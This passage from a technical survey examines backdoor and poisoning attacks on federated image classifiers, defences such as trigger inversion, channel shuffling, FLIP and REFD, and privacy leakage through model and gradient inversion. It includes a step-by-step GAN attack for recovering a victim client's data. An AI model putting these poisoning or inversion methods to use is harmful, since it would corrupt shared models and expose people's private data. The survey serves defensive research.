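Samples without the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor, just as the clean validation data in FedInv's hardest test could not.

Samples that do contain the trigger cause a different failure, because the poisoned global model gives them the attacker's label. Add a third feature to the classifier, with $x_3 = 1$ when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose the poisoned model is

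$$p = \text{sigmoid}(2x_1 + 6x_3).$$

When the server searches for a class 1 sample, the gradient is three times as large for $x_3$ as for $x_1$. Starting from zero, the search soon reaches $(0.3, 0, 0.9)$, which contains most of the trigger and very little of the real feature. On this sample, the poisoned model gives class 1 a probability of 0.998, with a loss of 0.0025. A clean model, $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$, gives it a probability of 0.65, with a loss of 0.44, so the server would conclude that removing the backdoor had made the model much worse.

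Honest clients would not remove the backdoor in this simple model, because their data have $x_3 = 0$ and training never changes that feature's weight. They would score as well as the malicious clients, so the samples would not distinguish the two groups. In a neural network, features share parameters, so ordinary training can weaken a backdoor. The clients whose training weakened it most would then get the worst scores.

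Whether generators for real networks find triggers in this way is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from data-free distillation.

### Backdoors that survive distillation

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether a student inherits a backdoor without being trained on the poisoned data. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor in 10% of its training images. They then distilled the teachers with ZSKT and CMI, which generate images, and with a third data-free method, which uses patches cut from a single large photograph. For comparison, they also distilled on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

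The table gives attack success rates for the teachers and for two sets of students, one trained on ZSKT's images and the other on clean images.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, ZSKT images | Student, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets grid | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Trojan 3×3 square | 98.7% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Trojan watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
| Trojan 8×8 square | 99.6% | 57.2% | 17.8% |
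| BadNets square | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| Clean-label | 94.3% | 17.5% | 2.1% |
| Invisible, few pixels changed | 99.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Invisible, small total change | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Sig | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The backdoor triggered by the BadNets grid, a small pattern in the corner of the image, transferred almost completely to a student trained on ZSKT's images and hardly at all to one trained on clean images. The two students had similar accuracy on ordinary images (71.9% and 74.6%), so the difference does not come from one learning much more than the other. Depending on the data-free method, between three and eight of the ten triggers had a success rate above 90% in the student.

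Sig, a faint pattern spread across the whole image, did not transfer at all. Hong and colleagues suggest that spread-out triggers fail to transfer, but their results do not consistently support this. The Trojan watermark is also spread out and reached 93.9%, and Blend, which mixes a pattern into the whole image, reached 74.4%.

Whether a backdoor transfers also depends on the network and the dataset. The success rate for the BadNets grid fell from 96.9% with a 16-layer teacher to 4.6% with a 40-layer one. On a dataset of traffic signs, all ten backdoors transferred through ZSKT. Hong and colleagues think the lower variety of images within each class may increase the risk.

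CMI adds terms that improve image quality, but its samples were no safer than ZSKT's. With the Trojan watermark teacher, CMI's student reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for ZSKT's, but its attack success rate was also higher, at 99.0%. With the BadNets square, the attack success rate was 95.9% for CMI and 37.8% for ZSKT. These rates measure how the student responds to images with the trigger, not how many of the samples contained it.

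### Tainted inputs and tainted labels

Hong and colleagues propose two ways for a backdoor to reach the student. One is through the inputs, which can be tainted because the poisoned teacher helps generate them. A new student has no backdoor, so adding the trigger changes the teacher's output but not the student's. ZSKT searches for inputs on which the two disagree, so it may move towards the trigger. The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often.

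The teacher's labels can also carry the backdoor. The patches from a single photograph contained no trigger and were made without a teacher, yet students trained on them had attack success rates of 99.6% for the BadNets grid and 100% for the Trojan watermark. The backdoor could only have come from the probabilities the teacher gave for each patch.

The generated images did not visibly contain the triggers either. To look for hidden traces, Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs for clean images from its outputs for images with the trigger, then applied it to the teacher's outputs for the distillation samples. The classifier flagged three to four times as many photograph patches for the Trojan watermark, which transferred, as for one of the invisible triggers, which did not. The generated images showed no such clear pattern, and Hong and colleagues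 left the cause to future work. It is therefore plausible but unproven that generated samples, the kind a federated server would use, carry traces of the trigger.

The study measures whether a backdoor transfers from teacher to student, not how client updates score on the samples. A student has to learn any backdoor from the teacher's outputs, whereas a client's model inherits it from the global model and never trains on the samples. The results show that the samples and the teacher's outputs together contain enough information to rebuild a backdoor, but not that a malicious update would score better on the samples than an honest one.

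The generators differ as well. ZSKT and CMI train theirs to produce disagreement with a student, while Zafar and colleagues use only cross-entropy, without a student. This removes one way the generator could be led to the trigger, though the three-feature example shows that cross-entropy can lead to it too. The labels also contain less information, since the server uses one class per sample instead of a full list of probabilities.

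A direct experiment would generate samples from a backdoored global model, then use them to score pairs of updates trained with and without the trigger. Zafar and colleagues did not test backdoors. Dou and colleagues did, and on CIFAR-10, SafeFL with mean-shift clustering classified every client correctly when attackers split a trigger between them. But SafeFL had already filtered the rounds it used to make its samples, so the global model was probably mostly clean.

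### Stronger backdoors and tainted data

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, studied teachers that are harder to distil safely. (Ziming Hong led this work, and Junyuan Hong led the 2023 study.) Non-transferable learning trains a model to work on one kind of input and fail on another. To make a backdoor, the researchers used clean CIFAR-10 images as the first kind and the same images with a trigger as the second. Training pushed the model's outputs and internal features for the two kinds as far apart as possible.

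With these teachers, Sig transferred almost perfectly. Students from three data-free methods had attack success rates of 99.9% to 100% and were still 46% to 66% accurate on clean images. The networks and two of the three methods differed from those used in 2023, so the change may not come entirely from the new kind of teacher. But a spread-out trigger may still end up in the server's samples.

Some of the other success rates are poor evidence that the trigger itself transferred. With the two BadNets triggers, CMI and another method, NAYER, produced students with a success rate of 100% but an accuracy of only 10.0%. A student that gave every image the attacker's label would have the same figures.

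Hong, Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to batch normalisation. The teacher's stored averages cover clean and triggered images together, and the generator tries to match them. The same would happen in a federated model that averages its clients' statistics. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 4 on images with the trigger. If three of ten equally weighted clients put the trigger on half of their images, the averaged mean is

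$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.6.$$

The generator can match this by producing 15% triggered samples or by putting a weak form of the trigger into all of them. Leaving out the statistics would remove this pressure to include the trigger, but DeepInversion's results suggest it would also make the samples much worse.

In a related experiment, the teacher performed well on CIFAR-10 photographs but failed on images of digits. The samples CMI generated from this teacher mixed features of both. This is more direct evidence that misleading data can show up in generated inputs, although the digits were whole images, not small triggers. In both experiments, the attacker controlled the teacher's entire training. A federated attacker controls only some of the updates and has to compete with honest clients, so the effect would probably be weaker.

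*BackWeak* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a teacher at a low learning rate with a weak trigger is enough to pass the backdoor reliably to students. This matters for federated learning because such fine-tuning changes the parameters less than the scaled attacks used in most experiments. *BackWeak* also argues that many triggers in earlier work act mainly as strong adversarial perturbations, which can mislead even a clean model. If so, a high attack success rate in a student doesn't prove that it inherited the backdoor. In the 2023 study, the Trojan 8×8 square had a success rate of 17.8% even in students trained on clean images, so not all of the 57.2% with ZSKT's images is evidence of transfer.

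Poisoned distillation images can give a student model a backdoor even when the teacher model is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of deer until a clean teacher classified them as frogs, added a small white square and kept only the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The student learned to associate the square with frogs. Ma and colleagues report that the attack still worked when they poisoned 10% of the deer images.

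A federated attacker cannot insert pictures directly into samples that the server generates itself. But a server that repairs its global model and keeps the old samples could have a similar problem. The inputs would retain any traces of the trigger, and the stored labels would still be those the poisoned model assigned. The server would have to discard all the samples and generate new ones from the repaired model.

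## Protecting the check from tainted samples and informed attackers

Generating new samples helps only if the server has a cleaner source for them or can recognise the tainted ones. The available protections all rely on something attackers have not influenced, such as an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the global model), a public model or a few real records.

### Early checkpoints

A server that saves its global models can generate samples from one that predates the attack. This works only if the attack began late or another defence kept it out of the early rounds, as Dou and colleagues assume for SafeFL.

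Some experiments start the attack only after a period of clean training. *iGRAIL* (2026), which proposes a federated system for healthcare, starts its attack in round 6 of 20. In *FLIP*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022) waited until the global model had converged, because a model attacked from the first round may never become accurate. That gives an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in a working model a good reason to wait, but not one who wants to ruin the model.

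Older checkpoints are more likely to be clean but usually less accurate. FedMAST, the defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), can build a history from updates it rates as low-risk, and it keeps suspicious rounds out of that history. A server could choose later checkpoints in the same way, but a wrong rating would let a poisoned one through.

Growing disagreement between the stored labels and the current global model is the warning sign. If the samples predate the cat-and-dog swap, a fifth of their labels conflict with the swapped model. Honest learning also changes some of the labels the model assigns, but a conflict concentrated in two classes is more suspicious. If the samples come from after the swap, their labels agree with the swapped model, so there is no warning.

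### A publicly pretrained model

Starting from a public model gives the server useful features before any client has contributed. But the final layer usually still has to learn the clients' classes, so labels in the first rounds can be poor. The server also has to trust whoever trained the public model.

A public image generator could supply the samples directly, but Bi and Li (2024) warn in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* that it can also introduce a backdoor. In the attack they study, someone tampers with the server's queries so that some generated images carry a trigger and a false label. Their server used GPT-4 to write prompts for DALL-E, and 20% of the images in each class except the attacker's target contained the trigger.

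Comparing client updates would not reveal this failure, because the server passes the backdoor to every client through the global model and the updates still resemble one another. Bi and Li instead look for unusually large activations inside the global model. They cap the activations in selected layers and lower the caps as far as possible without changing the model's outputs much on the synthetic images.

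In the three-feature classifier $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1 + 6x_3)$, a class 0 image with $x_1 = -1$ and the trigger gets a class 1 probability of 0.98, because $-2 + 6 = 4$. Capping each term at 2 reduces the sum to 0 and the probability to 0.50. A real class 1 example with $x_1 = 1$ is unaffected.

### Agreement between checkpoints

The server can also run each sample through several saved models and discard it if they assign different labels. This works only if at least one of the models lacks the error, because if they all share it, they assign the same label and the server keeps the sample.

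If some checkpoints predate the cat-and-dog swap and others follow it, they disagree on every cat and dog sample, so the server discards all of those samples. It then has no way to measure further damage to those classes. When a class has no samples left, the server should therefore suspend its decisions, or at least look for another source of samples.

Comparing labels can also miss a backdoor. The poisoned and clean three-feature models both assign the tainted sample $(0.3, 0, 0.9)$ to class 1, though with very different probabilities, so the check keeps it. Comparing probabilities would remove it, but would also remove samples whose probabilities changed through legitimate training.

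Models from a single training run share most of their history. FLCert, an existing defence, produces more independent models by dividing the clients into groups and training a separate global model for each, but an attacker who controls many clients can have some in every group. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) divided 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients into ten groups, so each group had about 24 fake clients. Their attack, PoisonedFL, raised FLCert's error rate on MNIST from 3.3% to 88.1%.

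### Adding a robust aggregation rule

The server can require an update to pass both the sample test and a rule that compares updates with one another. Suppose each test rejects 80% of malicious updates and accepts 90% of honest ones. If their errors are independent, the combination has

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96, \qquad \text{TNR} = 0.9^2 = 0.81.$$

The two tests' errors are probably not independent. Both can flag an honest client whose data covers few classes, and an attacker may be able to pass both with the same update.

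Strong disagreement between the tests suggests that at least one has failed. In the round with swapped classes, the mean rule accepts only malicious clients and the largest-group rule accepts only honest ones, so no client passes both. The server could then keep the old global model for another round, but an attacker who could keep causing such disagreement would stop training altogether.

FedMAST uses plain averaging in rounds that look reliable and a more robust rule in suspicious ones. This avoids some of the accuracy loss that robust rules cause when nobody is attacking. *FedFG* (2026) tests each client's classifier on generated features and removes outliers before robust aggregation. However, the server makes those features with an average of the clients' generators before checking any of them, so a malicious client can influence its own test. The features also bypass the earlier layers,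 as FedGen's do.

### Anchoring the samples to real records

Even 20 correctly labelled records, two per class, would expose the cat-and-dog swap, because the global model would misclassify all four cat and dog records. The server could then discard the generated samples of those classes. Slow drift is harder to detect, because a change that affects 2% of inputs would alter only 0.4 of the 20 predictions on average.

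The records need correct labels and must resemble the clients' data. If the global model does badly on them but most clients report good results on their own data, the records may be unrepresentative, or malicious clients may be lying about their results.

A model's accuracy on clean records does not reveal a backdoor. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) tries to get more information from a handful of clean records. The server uses them to probe each client's model through unlearning and compares how the losses respond. It reuses the same records for further probing, so it does not need to collect more.

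A server with a hundred representative records could run FLTrust instead of reconstructing samples. Reconstructed samples are most useful when the server's real records are good enough to check a few labels but too few to test every update.

### Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD

Hong and colleagues propose a protection that needs no real data. Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (knowledge distillation) tries to keep triggers out of the generated samples, then makes the student unlearn any backdoor that still gets through.

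Ordinary images activate many of a network's internal channels, whereas a trigger strongly activates only a few. Randomly reordering the channels in the teacher's last layers ruins most predictions for ordinary images but may leave the trigger's effect intact. The suspicion score compares the shuffled teacher $\tilde{T}$ with the original teacher $T$:

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \log D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde{T}(x)\,\Vert\,T(x)\big)$$

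A low score is suspicious because it means shuffling hardly changed the output. Suppose the original teacher gives an ordinary image probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two classes, and shuffling changes them to 0.30 and 0.70, for a score of 0.03. For an image with a trigger, shuffling might change the probabilities only from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of $-3.2$.

In the case that Hong and colleagues report, the score had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.984. This means that a randomly chosen clean image would score higher than a randomly chosen image with the trigger 98.4% of the time. The full method works as follows:

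1. Run ordinary data-free distillation and store some of the generated samples.
2. Shuffle the teacher's channels and score the stored samples. Accept the shuffle if at least 2% of the scores lie more than three standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 0.1% for a normal distribution. Otherwise try again, up to eight times.
3. Repeat the distillation with three shuffled teachers. When the original and shuffled teachers predict the same class, reward the generator for making their probabilities differ.
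4. Late in training, search for one small change $\delta$ that alters the student's outputs on most samples. Train the student to ignore it.

The last step solves

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_{\text{KL}}\big(S(x_i;\theta)\,\Vert\,S(x_i+\delta;\theta)\big),$$

where $S$ is the student and $\theta$ its parameters. If no shuffle passes the test in step 2, the method relies on this unlearning alone. If one does pass, Hong and colleagues decide whether to unlearn by checking how much clean accuracy the shuffling has cost. A server without real data could not check this.

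The table compares students trained by ZSKT alone with students trained by ZSKT plus the defence.

| Teacher and trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets grid | 96.9% → 0.7% | 71.9% → 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan watermark | 93.9% → 22.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan 3×3 square | 96.8% → 33.3% | 80.9% → 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, invisible trigger with small total change | 0.3% → 1.9% | 82.0% → 70.7% |
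| CIFAR-10, BadNets grid, 40-layer teacher | 4.6% → 10.7% | 84.2% → 76.9% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets grid | 99.5% → 13.0% | 87.0% → 78.4% |

The BadNets result is excellent, but the Trojan triggers still worked on a fifth to a third of images. With the invisible trigger and the 40-layer teacher, the backdoor hardly transferred even without the defence. Using the defence there lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points, and the attack success rate rose slightly. A user who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor could easily lose this much accuracy for no benefit.

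Hong and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, without selecting a good shuffle. Shuffling alone reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% for the BadNets grid but only to 57.0% for the Trojan watermark. Unlearning alone left the rate at 76.2% for the grid and 44.1% for the watermark. The two parts work better together on the watermark because they fail in different ways.

### Using the suspicion score in validation

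The shuffling score needs only the global model and a sample, so a server could use it to filter a validation set. Wrongly discarding a clean sample does little harm because the server can generate another. But if some classes naturally depend on few channels, the filter may remove most of their samples, so the server would have to check that every class is still represented.

The AUC of 0.984 may not hold for generated samples, because it was measured on real images with and without a complete trigger, and a generator may produce only traces of one. The score also would not detect swapped classes. A model that labels cats as dogs can use the same broad set of channels as a correct model, so shuffling would disrupt its predictions just as much.

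Even with a perfect filter, the server could not use the samples to detect backdoors, because a backdoor has no visible effect on samples without the trigger. The server would stop penalising clients for weakening the backdoor, but it still could not tell which clients were strengthening it.

The unlearning step is harder to transfer because scoring does not train a student model. The server could apply the step to the global model, but might lose accuracy in every round. If it applied the step to each client's model before scoring, it would be testing a model that the client did not send and might erase the evidence it was looking for.

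### Trigger inversion and FLIP

The shortcut that taints samples can also expose the backdoor. Trigger inversion starts with ordinary images and searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign them to a chosen class. For an image $x$, a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$ that determines where the pattern replaces the image, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta.$$

The search minimises the loss for the target class plus a penalty on the size of the mask:

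$$\ell(x', y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Neural Cleanse, a well-known version from 2019, repeats this for every class. If one class needs an exceptionally small pattern, the model may have a backdoor. In the three-feature classifier, an image with $x_1 = -1$ and no trigger belongs to class 0. Increasing $x_3$ by just over a third changes the prediction, whereas $x_1$ would have to rise by more than 1, so the smallest change points to the trigger.

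FLIP moves this search to the clients. In each round, honest clients use their own images to look for triggers in the global model. They add the triggers they find to copies of these images, keep the correct labels and train on both versions. The server averages all the updates without trying to identify malicious ones, so in principle FLIP could work with secure aggregation. The trained model can also reject inputs when its highest class probability is below a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.3 or 0.4.

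They tested FLIP with four malicious and six honest clients in every round, after the model had converged. The table gives attack success rates, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | FLTrust | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% (98.7%) | 0.1% (97.6%) | 20.6% (92.0%) | 1.9% (96.6%) |
| FashionMNIST | 100% (80.4%) | 20.0% (73.2%) | 35.4% (74.6%) | 17.7% (73.0%) |
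| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% (77.8%) | 18.8% (40.3%) | 68.7% (74.9%) | 22.9% (71.3%) |

Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences fail against this attack, but Krum did slightly better than FLIP on MNIST and about as well on FashionMNIST. FLIP's advantage is clear only on CIFAR-10, where Krum cut the model's accuracy by almost half. The tests covered only fixed patches. The theoretical guarantee applies to a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client, and it requires the recovered trigger to be close enough to the real one.

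A server could run the same search on its reconstructed samples. If it found a suspicious pattern, it could add the pattern to samples from other classes and train the global model to keep their original labels. This would be better than rejecting every client whose model responds to the pattern, because honest clients' models inherit the backdoor from the global model. But the samples would need correct labels, and if they look like noise, the search may find patterns that do not affect real photographs.

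### Attackers who can reconstruct the samples

Clients receive the global model, so a malicious client can also reconstruct samples from it. Its random starting noise will differ from the server's, but if it knows the server's method, its samples will probably share many of the same blind spots. It could then estimate an update's score before sending it, although it would not know the other clients' scores, which the threshold may depend on.

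Attackers may also see enough of the trajectory to imitate trajectory matching. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 clients per round, the attacker sees the global model in about two thirds of the rounds. An attacker with one client sees it in a tenth of them.

A server can keep its root dataset and other parts of a defence from clients. Bi and Li, for example, do not send their activation caps to clients until training ends, so that malicious clients cannot adapt to them. But accept and reject decisions can still reveal something about secret data. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the server tests updates on a private validation set and pays clients only for those it accepts, so an attacker can tell from the payments which of its updates passed.

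To test how much reconstructed data helps attackers, Xie and colleagues applied DynaFed's method to the global models from 40 attack-free rounds. Classifiers trained on the resulting data had error rates of 9.9% on MNIST and 24.7% on FashionMNIST. Fake clients then used the data to imitate honest training and prepare two existing attacks.

Attacks that used honest clients' actual models caused higher error rates than attacks that used reconstructed data in 14 of 16 comparisons. With the median rule on MNIST, one attack produced an error rate of 8.4% with actual models and 4.7% with reconstructed data, the same as with no attack. With the trimmed mean, the two error rates were nearly equal (5.7% and 5.5%, compared with 2.1% without an attack).

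These attackers used the data to imitate honest updates, not to predict a validation score, so the experiment does not directly test an informed attack on reconstructed samples. The attackers also had 40 clean rounds, which a server could have used to make its own clean samples.

### PoisonedFL and the limits of secret data

The PoisonedFL attack needs neither real nor reconstructed data. Earlier attacks often push the model in different directions in different rounds, so part of the damage cancels out. PoisonedFL pushes in a consistent direction, so the small effects that get past a defence add up over thousands of rounds.

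Xie and colleagues tested the attack against FLTrust with a clean, randomly chosen root dataset of 100 examples. The error rate rose from 3.4% to 88.7% on MNIST and from 34.8% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of shopping records, FLTrust assigned the malicious updates about as much trust on average as the honest ones. Keeping real reference data secret therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

None of the eight defences in the study scores updates by their loss on validation samples, so it is unclear how well SafeFL or the method of Zafar and colleagues would work. The server could detect an error rate near 90% with any reasonable fixed set of samples and return to an earlier checkpoint. Identifying the clients responsible would be harder if each update did little damage on its own.

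### The data-free attack behind REFD

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fabricated Flips*, studied attackers who use the received global model to generate harmful training images. One version makes the model less confident, while the other biases it towards one class. Only 2.6% of updates made of random parameters passed MultiKrum on FashionMNIST, and 6.6% on CIFAR-10, whereas updates trained on the generated images passed between 70% and 89% of the time. Against four defences, attacks using the generated images were also more effective than attacks using real images with false labels.

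Their own defence, REFD, runs each client's model on a small set of real images with equally many in each class. It measures the standard deviation of the numbers of images that the model assigns to each class. The balance value $B$ is the inverse of this standard deviation, or 1 if the standard deviation is zero. The confidence value $V$ is the average of the highest probability that the model gives for each image. With equal weights, the score is

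$$D = \frac{2BV}{B + V},$$

and the server rejects a fixed number of clients with the lowest scores.

Suppose the server has 1,000 images and an honest model's class counts have a standard deviation of 5. Then $B = 0.2$, and with $V = 0.8$ the score is 0.32. A biased model with a standard deviation of 100 would score only 0.02. Halving the honest model's confidence would reduce its score only to 0.27. With ten times as many images and the same proportions in each class, halving the confidence would reduce the score only from 0.039 to 0.038. The formula therefore detects bias much better than it detects low confidence.

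REFD nevertheless worked against both versions of the attack. On FashionMNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and 20% malicious clients, the global model reached more than 70% accuracy against one version and almost 75% against the other. Bulyan, which combines MultiKrum with a trimmed mean, reached about 40%. Reducing the reference set from 10,000 images to 1,000 made no significant difference.

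Reconstructed samples could replace the real images only if they covered the classes evenly and had the right labels. But REFD's score doesn't measure whether individual predictions are correct. A model that swaps cats and dogs still makes balanced, confident predictions, so REFD would accept it even when using real images. Huang and colleagues designed REFD to defend against their own attacks. A server that needs to detect swapped classes should also measure accuracy on the real labels.

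## What reconstructed samples reveal about clients' data

With reconstructed samples, the server doesn't need to ask clients for real data, but the samples can still reveal something about the clients because the global model was trained on their data.

### What the samples can contain

Suppose the server computes its samples $S$ from the global model $w$ and random noise. The noise has nothing to do with the clients' data $D$, so anything in $S$ about the clients came through $w$. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality,

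$$I(D; S) \le I(D; w),$$

where the mutual information $I(D; S)$ measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $D$. The samples therefore contain nothing about the clients that the model does not. Anyone who has the model could make similar samples.

The inequality applies only to what the server computes from $w$. FedGen's server also uses the clients' label counts, and a server that corrects its batch-normalisation variances uses each client's statistics. These inputs can add information about individual clients that the averaged model lacks.

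The inequality also does not account for the effort needed to extract information. An encrypted letter and its key together contain everything in the letter, but the decrypted copy is much easier to read. Similarly, few people could find a face in a model's million parameters, even if they would easily recognise it in a reconstructed image.

Samples can also outlast the model they came from, as SafeFL's fixed set does. If a client withdraws in round 100, its influence on the global model may fade, but the stored samples do not change. A server might also share its samples with an auditor or a validation committee that never received the global model.

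A prior can make hidden information recognisable. A generator trained on public portraits produces plausible faces, so the global model is needed only to select the face that fits the label. If the portraits are unrelated to the clients, the generator adds no information about the clients, and the inequality still holds. But the result may look like a real client, whereas plain inversion would have produced noise.

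### Averages, likenesses and records

How much a sample exposes depends mainly on who supplied the data for its class. If thousands of people contributed pictures of shirts, a sample labelled "shirt" can at best show what those shirts have in common. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, prove this for a simple case of dataset condensation. With linear features and one artificial sample per class, the best sample is the class average,

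$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i.$$

If a class has 5,000 records, each contributes a five-thousandth of the average. If it has only one record, the average is that record. If it has two records from different clients, each client can work out the other's data. For example, if the average age is 47 and one client's record has an age of 34, the age in the other record must be 60.

When a class corresponds to one person, as in face recognition, the features its images share are that person's features. A reconstructed sample can then be a recognisable likeness of the person without copying any photograph. Similarly, if each phone in a speaker-recognition system supplies only its owner's voice, the samples for one class describe one client, even though the server has inverted only the global model. Balanced validation makes this worse because the server generates samples for every class, and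 therefore for every person.

An actual training record is harder to recover from a trained model, since many different inputs can produce the same response. Recovery is more likely when a class has very few records or when the server uses an update from a client that trained on very few.

### From Fredrikson to generative inversion

Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) could roughly reconstruct a person's face from a recognition model knowing only the person's name. According to *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (Huang, Lei and Xiang, 2023), the method worked well for simple networks but less well for convolutional ones.

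Hitaj and colleagues (2017) attacked a model while participants were still training it. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, mistakes for real ones. The malicious participant uses the shared model as the discriminator. In Hitaj's setting the participants trained the model one after another, and Huang, Lei and Xiang adapted the attack to federated averaging. Suppose the victim has classes a and b and the attacker has b and c. In each round, the attacker

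1. trains a generator until the global model assigns its output to class a;
2. labels the generated samples as class c and adds them to its own data;
3. trains on these data and returns the update.

The false labels train the global model to distinguish real examples of class a from the attacker's imitations. Honest training on the real examples then makes the model a better guide for the attacker's generator. Huang, Lei and Xiang report that the attacker obtains samples with the same distribution as the victim's. These samples are typical characters if class a contains many people's handwriting, but likenesses of a person if it contains only that person's face. Secure aggregation does not stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the global model. A validation test might stop it, because the attacker has to train on false labels.

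Later attacks gave the generator a head start. The attacker first trains a generator $G$ on public images that resemble the private ones, then searches for an input $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \; \big[-\log f_w(G(z))_y + \lambda R(z)\big],$$

where $R$ penalises implausible results. The first term is the cross-entropy that Zafar and colleagues use to train their generator. But theirs learns only from the global model, whereas this one has already learned what faces look like.

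### How often inversion produces a likeness

Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for generative inversion, but they usually score the results with another classifier trained on the same task and the same private data as the model under attack. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-examined 27 combinations of attacks, models and datasets. They gave Gemini 2.0, a general model that handles images and text, each reconstruction with four real pictures of the target and asked whether it showed the same person. For one dataset of dogs, they asked about the breed instead.

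The table gives some of their results for faces. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs, FFHQ contains portraits from Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

| Attack and private data | Public images behind the generator | Success according to the classifier | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
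| IFGMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA, CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |

The attack's success depends heavily on the public images. Replacing FFHQ with more closely matched CelebA images raised the same attack's success rate against the same target model from 48.5% to 73.7%. With faces from art, the attack essentially failed. Gemini's answer was also "yes" for 4.4% of pairs of real photographs of different people, so a rate of 1.6% is no evidence of likeness.

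Ho and colleagues conclude that actual leakage stays below 80% in every combination. It may be higher, because Gemini recognised only 93.8% of real matching pairs. If its error rates were the same on reconstructions, the highest measured rate of 79.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 84%. At either rate, the best attacks produced a recognisable face for most targets.

These experiments show what can happen when each class is one person and the attacker has a good prior. They did not use federated models, whose accuracy may be lower when client data are uneven. A generator trained only against a classifier of clothing or digits poses a much smaller risk.

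### Final models, model histories and client updates

The final global model generally reveals less about clients' data than the series of global models, which reveals less than the clients' separate updates. This order follows from the data-processing inequality, because the server computes every global model from the updates and the final model is only the last in the series.

The two-feature classifier shows how much averaging hides. Add a constant $b$, so that the probability of class 1 is $\text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$. One gradient step on a class 1 record $x$ changes the parameters by

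$$\Delta w = \eta(1-p)\,x, \qquad \Delta b = \eta(1-p).$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x$ exactly, so a client that trained for one step on $(1, 5)$ would reveal its record. If the parameters start at zero and the step uses both $(1, 5)$ and $(3, 1)$, the same division gives $(2, 3)$, which matches neither record. By the end of training, the model has accumulated thousands of such changes, and no simple division separates them.

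Gradient inversion reconstructs data from an update. In *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say it is usually a greater threat than model inversion because it recovers private inputs more precisely. Huang (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, found that when clients use the same data in several learning tasks, colluding servers can combine the clients' updates to reconstruct the data much better than a single server could.

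A series of global models may reveal almost as much as separate updates when few clients take part in each round. *FedFG* cites work by Lam and colleagues in which the server can sometimes infer individual updates despite secure aggregation. For example, if three clients' updates add up to 12 in one round, and two of those clients send the same updates in another round for a total of 8, the third client's update was 4. Real updates change between rounds, so the calculation is usually less exact.

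Clients can exploit the series too. In the attack by Wei and colleagues, a malicious client sends updates that raise the global model's loss on one class. Honest clients with examples of that class then produce larger gradients for it, which stand out in the combined update. The attacker searches for inputs that would produce those gradients. The attack recovered training images from batches of 32, even when the attacker knew nothing about the data's distribution.

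A server that scores clients' models unencrypted already has the most revealing source of information about their data, so reconstructing samples from the global model adds little to what it could learn. The samples pose a greater privacy risk when the system hides individual updates from the server or shares the samples with others. FedInv and FedREDefense are riskier than reconstruction from the global model because they invert each client's update.

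### Unrealistic samples are not necessarily private

*FedFG* argues that a server can keep synthetic samples in plain form because they do not correspond one-to-one with original records, which reduces direct leakage. The class average of 47 is a counterexample because it matches neither of the two records, but a client that holds one record can still use it to work out the age in the other.

Reconstructed samples that look like noise may still reveal information about clients' data. For example, rearranging a photograph's pixels in a fixed order makes it unrecognisable, but anyone who knows the order can restore it perfectly. Optimisation does not scramble samples in such a simple way, but their appearance still cannot show how much information somebody could extract from them.

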